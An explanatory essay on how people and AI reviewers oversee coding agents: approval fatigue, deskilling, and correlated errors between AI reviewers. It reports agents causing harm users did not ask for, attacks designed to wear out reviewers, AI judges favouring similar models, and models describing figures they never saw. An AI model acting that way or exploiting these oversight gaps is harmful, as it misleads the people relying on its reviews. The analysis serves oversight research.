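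Plans are a more informative comparison. When the agent presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. The same people can evidently disagree with the agent when it asks about something they care about and can judge. Part of the difference must come from the question, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. Marta has opinions about how customers should split a payment, but probably none about the command that lists the files in a folder.

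Many users have also changed their settings so that they see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without their approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These rates apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it is.

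These prompts can also leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 cases and uninformative prompts in 31. A prompt to run a script called "setup", for example, may not show what the script will do. Even if Marta read that prompt for a full minute, she couldn't tell from it whether the script was dangerous.

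Reviewing an agent's finished code and checking its actions before approving them seem to be separate habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

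Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey suggests that warning people about the risks will not be enough, but it doesn't show that awareness makes them careless, because people who review less closely may run into more problems.

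### When it pays to skip

Skipping a prompt can be a reasonable choice for the person who sees it. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that careful reading catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and that a mistake costs the user two hours, or 7,200 seconds, of repair work. The average time that reading saves per prompt is

0.001 × 0.8 × 7,200 = 5.8 seconds

If reading a prompt takes ten seconds, the user loses an average of about four seconds on each one they read. Over 1,000 prompts, they would spend 2 hours and 47 minutes reading to save an average of 1 hour and 36 minutes. With these numbers, reading every prompt saves time on average only if more than about 1 in 576 is dangerous.

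The answer changes if the harm reaches other people. Suppose Marta loses two hours to a bad command in the billing program, and customers and colleagues lose 20. The total is 22 hours, so reading saves an average of 63 seconds per prompt, more than six times the ten seconds it takes. But Marta spends those ten seconds herself, while other people get most of the benefit. Economists call harm that falls on others an *externality*. Someone who counts only their own time will skip prompts that everyone affected would want them to read.

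Fatigue gives people another reason to stop reading, because it lowers the share of dangerous commands they catch. If ten seconds of tired reading catches only 5% of them, it saves about four seconds per prompt, even counting the harm to others.

Users rarely know any of these numbers and can't easily learn them from experience. After 500 unread prompts, 61% of users would not yet have met a dangerous one. They would reasonably conclude that skipping is safe, though they would have learned nothing about how bad the rare case can be. Averaging also obscures the difference between losing two hours and permanently losing a database. The calculation assumes that danger arrives at random, but an attacker can change that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking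 summaries.

Users can also choose which prompts to read. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 prompts involve deletions, payments or passwords, and that these account for 90% of the danger. Reading one of them saves over four minutes on average, compared with about half a second for any of the others. A sensible user would read the 20 and skip the rest.

People do review actions somewhat more closely when more is at stake. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny depended on the task's importance and the action's consequences, but also on trust and time pressure. Respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues were only a little more selective about sensitive access: 21% often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet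 and outside services. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose mistakes could injure people, reported skipping close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who stop approving each action may still be watching in another way. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) used data from millions of interactions to study how Claude Code's users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced users, where a turn is one stretch of work between starting and stopping.

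Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* repeats that interpretation but relies on the same data. On this view, Marta has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and may be supervising better than before.

Other explanations fit the same two trends. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users started with manual approval because it was the default at the time, so some of the shift may just be people finding the settings. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay. Two rising averages also do not show that the people who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt.

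The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar answers, with 65% saying they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Most of these interruptions are steering, which keeps the work useful but is only partly a safeguard.

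Some evidence suggests that people are overseeing agents less overall. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, though the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled in that time, so they may have needed to intervene less. When business customers and others built their own agents on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' simplest actions and 67% of the most complex. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it in other ways. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review and did not use more safeguards.

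The data are consistent with a real change in how people supervise agents, but they do not show that the new way catches as many problems as careful approval would. It may still be better than approval prompts that nobody was reading.

To tell whether oversight has weakened or become better targeted, researchers would need to know which actions people stop. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, and 10 of the 1,000 contain a harmful action. Interrupting at random would stop about one of the harmful turns. A user who stopped eight would be supervising well, despite leaving more than 900 turns alone. The February study's measure would show the same 9% interruption rate in both cases.

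Real harmful actions are too rare and too hard to identify to count easily, but researchers could plant harmless imitations, as the August study did, in sessions where people work on their own projects. They could then compare new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty, and record whether each interruption came before or after the damage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signs of fading attention, such as review time that does not increase with the complexity of the work, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A fall in rejections would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean the agent had improved.

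The change of default gives Anthropic a chance to collect such data. Individual and team plans switched in August 2026, and enterprise plans were due to follow later. For a while, similar developers worked under different defaults, which many of them had not chosen. Comparing how often the two groups stopped a harmful action in time would provide much better evidence than counting the prompts they approved.

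## What happens to a reviewer's skill when AI does the work?

A reviewer who pays full attention can still approve a faulty change if they don't know what the fault looks like. Marta learned to recognise faults in billing code by writing it, and she now writes very little. *Deskilling* means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the task. There is less evidence for deskilling than for lapses in attention, and the best-known studies disagree.

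### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but the operators still have to do the tasks the engineers can't work out how to automate. Mostly, they watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

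Taking over from a machine is harder than running the process by hand used to be, because something has usually gone wrong and the operator needs unusual actions and more skill than normal. But the operator now gets less practice, because the machine does the routine work. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of when to act and how strongly. A formerly experienced operator may overcorrect, and then struggle to tell whether abnormal readings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control.

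Knowledge fades as well. People most easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand an industrial plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this experience. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they step in. Some manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

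Bainbridge argued that the people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because reliable machines give people the least practice. Mitchell and colleagues sum up the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer" and apply it to AI agents.

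Deskilling on Marta's team could mean that Marta's skill fades, that new engineers never acquire it, or that the team no longer knows how its billing program works. These losses happen at different speeds and need different remedies.

### When an expert's skill fades

People in aviation have worried about this kind of skill loss for decades. In 2009 Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after its automatic flight system detected faulty speed readings and handed control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as a case of skill degradation. But the contributing cause it quotes from the accident report is that the pilots had no training in manual flying at high altitude, so they may never have had the skill they needed. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to improve pilots' manual flying. According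 to *An Intelligent Evaluation Algorithm for Pilot Flight Training Ability*, flight data also showed pilots making more errors when they flew by hand. That trend fits Bainbridge's argument but doesn't show that automation caused it.

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

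The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done in the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

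The study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795. The later patients were also slightly younger and more often men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

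Other results in the paper fit poorly with a loss of skill. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the AI did not make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, although advanced adenomas are often larger and so harder to miss.

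Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. To rule out another explanation, the researchers also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time.

A newer study found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

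| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval does not rule out a modest fall of about five points. Since AI had not helped those doctors find more polyps, they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning during their roughly two years in the study, which could hide some harm.

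*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines skill loss in a way that addresses this problem. People have lost skill if, after a period of using AI, they make worse decisions without it than they would have made had they never used it. Neither colonoscopy study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so neither measured this directly.

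Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may wear off. They also describe a three-year study in which unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

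Nobody has a good estimate of how fast experts' skills fade. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted forgetting rates to four cases and concluded that motor skills fade slowly and weakly learned knowledge fades quickly, with the fastest rate 25 times the slowest. But its rate for pilots comes from tests of situational awareness, which is not a motor skill, and its rate for weakly learned knowledge comes from students who were still learning the material.

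An expert's lost skill should at least be fairly easy to restore. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out, in discussing medical training, that earlier assessments make the decline visible and that the remedy is to bring back the practice AI displaced. Marta could go back to writing billing code if her employer gave her the time.

### When a novice never learns

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

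The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but the 4.15-point difference it reports is about 15% of the quiz's 27 points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on questions to the assistant.

The largest gap was on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). People without AI had practised this more, because their median participant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. More than half of all participants had at least seven years of coding experience and were novices only at Trio, so experienced engineers can also miss out on learning when their team adopts a new tool.

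The trial lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence about skills that take years to build. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn. On the other hand, they used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because agents require even less of the user.

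AI can help people who are trying to learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed or forbade them to use AI. They told the students that their main task was to learn and that their pay depended on their performance. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. A small group had AI write the essay. Those essays earned higher marks, but the advantage was gone when the same students wrote another essay without AI a week later. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the students chose how to use AI.

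The different incentives may explain much of the difference between the two trials. If so, a junior engineer on Marta's team is closer to Shen and Tamkin's participants, because the company rewards finished features. Two other experiments suggest that it matters how much thinking people still do for themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that, among 1,222 people, those who lost access to AI after 10 to 15 minutes solved fewer problems and gave up more often than those who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and found that later skill was more closely related to how much people had reasoned independently than to how often they had asked AI for help.

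Novices can start to fall behind on their first task, and their managers may not notice, because there is no earlier score to compare against and the finished work may look fine. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired. Fixing the problem also takes longer for novices than for experts, because novices have to build the skill from the beginning. This is best done while the company still employs someone who can teach them.

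### When a team no longer knows its own system

A team's knowledge of a program can become outdated even if nobody forgets anything. If agents rewrite a random 5% of the billing program each month, 54% of the code that Marta's team once knew remains after a year, and 29% after two years. When people wrote the program, at least one person learned about each new part by writing it, but now someone has to read the new code to learn about it.

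Reading and approving an agent's changes seems to be a poor substitute. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses with either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines. The agent showed its edits for approval and summarised what it had done.

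Students with the agent finished faster and built more accurate programs, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. All the students then added features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better at this, but it did worse once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the better programs it started with.

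These were students building a small game for course credit, and nobody had told them to expect questions about the code. Still, some professionals describe the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. These remarks don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest it can develop within months.

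Bodkin and colleagues treat understanding as collective, so no single engineer has to understand everything as long as some responsible person understands each important part. General coding practice will not restore this understanding if it is lost. Marta could write code every weekend and still not know how her company's refunds work. The team would have to study its own program, perhaps with an AI system to explain it, and the reasons for past decisions may not be in the code. Relearning the program also takes longer as it grows, and agents can make it grow quickly.

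### Skills that people may no longer need

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few programmers, for example, can write the machine instructions a computer runs, because programs called compilers produce them reliably. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the small body of evidence on AI deskilling with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. It adds that people working with AI are often more capable than before, even if they would now do worse alone.

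The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* replies that the calculator took a generation to weaken people's mental arithmetic, whereas AI is changing expert work within months. Another difference is that compilers follow exact rules, while an agent has to interpret what someone wanted, and somebody must notice when it misunderstands. A team can safely lose a skill if the tool that replaces it rarely fails, or if the team has another way to catch the failures.

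Directing agents may also be a skill of its own. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible for them. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, mainly building for agents and directing them. These results are self-reported. Choudhuri also warns that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers must judge it themselves.

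Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of who directs agents well. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. When success required firm evidence, such as passing tests, people in software occupations succeeded in 34% of the sessions that produced code, and everyone else succeeded in 29%. Under a looser measure that included partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%.

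Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Novices at the task reached the stricter standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

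The results suggest that people can direct agents without being programmers, but they provide less evidence about oversight. An AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. More importantly, the study defined success as people accomplishing what they set out to do. The accountant would notice a wrong total, but perhaps not that the script saves customers' bank details where anyone can read them. The study could not count the unnoticed faults that a reviewer is there to find.

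### Learning to review without doing the work

Shen and Tamkin write that supervising AI-written code requires being able to read it, debug it and understand the concepts behind it. They expect the details of writing code, such as remembering exact commands, to matter less. Anthropic's results suggest that supervisors also need to know the subject, which for Marta means knowing how refunds and currencies should work.

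People may be able to learn these things without typing any code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants who copied the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it. The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%. Two others had the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and averaged 86%. These groups were tiny and people chose their own methods, but the pattern suggests that learning depends on working through a problem rather than on writing the code.

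People who already have expertise may also learn more from AI's work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood the agent's code better. Neither result shows how someone who starts out as a reviewer would acquire that expertise.

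Lack of feedback is likely to be the main difficulty. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it was right. An engineer whose own code fails a test finds out within seconds. If Marta approves a faulty change, she may not find out for months, if ever. If she rejects a sound one, she may never learn that it would have worked.

A direct test would train some new engineers by having them write code and others by having them review agents' code, with quick feedback on faults the researchers planted. The researchers would then test how many faults each group could catch several months later. The coding trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Balepur and colleagues tested people almost immediately after their tasks, so they cannot answer this question.

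## Can AI systems check other AI systems on people's behalf?

When people review less closely and know less about the work, a team can have an AI reviewer do more of the checking. An AI reviewer doesn't tire, so Marta's fortieth pull request of the day gets the same attention as the first. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. AI reviewers are also fast. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) studied 248,641 pull requests that AI agents had written and AI had reviewed, and found that the first AI review typically arrived within five minutes.

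AI reviewers also find faults that people have missed. Anthropic examined past incidents on its chat service, claude.ai, and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. Anthropic's engineers and any checks it had at the time had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them would have been a real gain.

But people wrote the code in that test, and Claude now writes most of the code the company merges. The reviewer therefore mostly checks code from a system much like itself, and may be worse at spotting that system's mistakes than people's. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which take up engineers' time and can lead them to ignore the reviewer.

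### How much AI reviewers catch

Public code offers only indirect evidence. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared the outcomes of agent-written pull requests on GitHub that received comments from different kinds of reviewer. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests with comments only from automated reviewers, and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers rather than replace them.

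But the merge rate is a poor measure of a reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer that finds a serious fault also prevents a merge, and a pull request may have received no human comments because nobody wanted it. Projects left 20% of the first group open without a decision, compared with 10% of the second, which fits that explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that the correlation does not establish a cause.

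They also looked for noise in 98 pull requests that had comments only from automated reviewers and were closed without merging. In 60% of these, fewer than a third of the comments mentioned anything on a list of serious problems, such as crashes, security holes or poor performance. They did not do the same for merged pull requests, so noisy comments may be just as common there. The most frequent reviewer in the group was GitHub's security-scanning service, which is not a general-purpose AI reviewer. Still, an earlier analysis they cite found that developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI reviewers' comments, depending on the tool. If Marta's experience is similar, she may start to skip the AI's comments, as users skip approval prompts.

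Planted errors give a more direct measure, because the researcher knows what a reviewer should have found. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 research papers submitted to an AI conference. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, and others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Alharbi had checked that a reader could detect each one. Two AI models then reviewed the papers and found 12.1% of the errors.

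Telling the models to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures raised the share of errors they caught to 22.2%, so they still missed most of them. Part of the problem was that the models usually did not check a paper's numbers unless told to, although a reader might assume that a detailed review includes such a check.

Other results suggest that the models wrote plausible reviews without examining the papers closely. When Alharbi gave them only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not received. When given the figures, the models found fewer errors and gave higher scores. Human reviewers had given clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group.

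The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are well behind the best current systems, so these rates probably understate what a newer model would catch. The rates also can't be compared with a human rate, because the conference's reviewers read the papers before Alharbi added the errors. With text alone and no instruction to verify, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1%. A team that used both models would find more errors than a team that ran Qwen twice, as long as the two models didn't miss the same errors.

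### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose Marta's team runs two AI reviewers on every change, and each misses 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, 4% of defects get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But the same defects are often hard for both reviewers, so one tends to miss what the other misses. Mistakes that two systems tend to make on the same items are called *correlated errors*.

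To calculate the effect, let *M*₁ equal 1 if the first reviewer misses a defect and 0 if it catches it, and define *M*₂ in the same way for the second. Their product is 1 only when both miss, so the probability of a shared miss is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the *covariance*, which measures how far the two vary together:

P(both miss) = E[*M*₁] · E[*M*₂] + Cov(*M*₁, *M*₂)

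If each reviewer misses a share *p* of defects, the first term is *p*². The covariance is the correlation *ρ* multiplied by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the covariance is *ρp*(1 − *p*). This gives

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each reviewer misses 20% of defects (*p* = 0.2) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (*ρ* = 0.5), both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of defects. That is three times the 4% they would both miss if their errors were independent. If 100 of 1,000 changes are defective, 12 get past both reviewers instead of 4. The escape rate, the share of all changes that are defective and pass unnoticed, rises from 0.4% to 1.2%.

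The table below also gives the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches:

| Each reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss | First reviewer's misses caught by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12.0% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |

A reviewer that catches 80% of defects on its own may catch only 40% of those that got past the first check, which are the ones that matter most.

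Correlation also makes the problem hard to notice. A team might use the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many defects remain, as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching, marking and recatching animals. Suppose there are 100 defects and each of two reviewers finds 80. If the reviewers are independent, they share 64 findings, and the usual estimate of the total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. The team has found 96 defects and correctly expects about four more. At a correlation of 0.5, however, the reviewers share 72 findings, and the estimate falls to 89. The team has found 88 defects, so it expects about one more, although twelve remain.

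### Do different models make different mistakes?

AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

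Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to remove that agreement. Their measure, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

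CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong option in a third of those shared failures, so the expected agreement is about 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so it distinguishes confident answers from near guesses. Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

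Some of that trend may come from the questions, since those that better models still get wrong may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Both studies also predate the models now in use. Fewer faults can escape even as the correlation rises. If better models cut the miss rate from 20% to 10% while the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of faults that both reviewers miss falls from 12% to 7.3%. The second opinion becomes less valuable, however, because the second reviewer now catches only 27% of what the first one missed.

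Many teams use the same product to write code and to review it. Of the AI-reviewed pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb studied, 84% had a review from the product that had written the code. Among those written by GitHub's Copilot, about 96% did. Two products can run on the same underlying model, and one product can run on several, so these figures are only a rough guide to whether a model was checking its own work. The study did not measure how many faults the reviewers caught.

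In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026), Song tested how the choice of reviewer affects the share of errors found. An AI model, probably Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each of which contained five planted errors. When the same model reviewed each piece twice, each time in a fresh session, it found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4, a leading model from another company, raised the share to 56.7%.

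Song found no significant difference in performance between two GPT-5.4 reviews and the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study is small, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews. It may also understate the benefit of a different model, because it used planted errors rather than the model's own mistakes, which a reviewer running the same model should be most likely to repeat.

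Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a November paper, also found that accuracy mattered at least as much as difference. They had 15 models judge whether fixed claims were true and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. For the general case, where the reviewers' miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ differ, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

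In one of their comparisons, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, the correlation fell and the share rose slightly. The same could happen to Marta. Her two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If she replaces one with a very different reviewer that misses 40%, and the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.2, both reviewers will still miss about 12% of defects. When choosing a second reviewer, she should look first for accuracy, and then for mistakes that differ from the first reviewer's.

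### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

These calculations require knowing which items are defective. In ordinary work nobody knows that, and agreement between reviewers can look like proof that nothing is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. That rate doesn't apply to Marta's team, because half of the study's paired claims were false by design, whereas most changes to a program are sound.

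They propose a partial solution that checks for contradictions instead of using an answer key. Marta could ask both AI reviewers whether a change leaves every refund total as it was, and then ask separately whether it alters any refund total. The correct answer to exactly one of these questions is yes. If both reviewers answer yes to both, Marta knows without reading the code that they share a mistake. The share of question pairs on which this happens is a *consistency floor*, a minimum for how often the reviewers are wrong together.

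The method cannot detect a shared mistake when both reviewers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers look like two correct answers. Suppose Marta tests 100 pairs of claims and both reviewers accept the false claim in ten. If they also accept the true claim in six of those, she can detect six shared mistakes and will miss the other four. More consistent reviewers contradict themselves less, so the number she detects can fall towards zero while shared mistakes remain.

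Gorbett and colleagues also used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether claims were true. Probes from two models both accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated. Another classifier ranked jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a shared mistake above a correct claim 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets this fell to 64–66%. The ranking might help people decide which jointly accepted claims to review first, but it is too unreliable to justify skipping the rest.

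### When judges prefer familiar work

Many AI reviewers score work as well as look for faults, for example to choose between two solutions or to decide which model is best. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They compared these judgments with the answering models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. One large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order.

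The pattern extended beyond models from the same family. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy. Excluding a judge's own answers therefore does not make its scoring neutral.

Kim and colleagues describe one way an AI judge can overrate another model. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it assesses, it marks that answer as correct. This can happen without any bias toward its own output, because the judge is applying the best standard it has. In their study, judges overrated most models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

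If Marta's team let an AI reviewer choose between an engineer's design and an agent's, the reviewer might pick the agent's for reasons that have little to do with customers. Hiding who wrote each design would not remove this bias if the reviewer favours a familiar way of solving the problem.

### Weaker systems that supervise stronger ones

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge on their own. Most use AI for part of the checking and try to leave people with a question they can still answer themselves.

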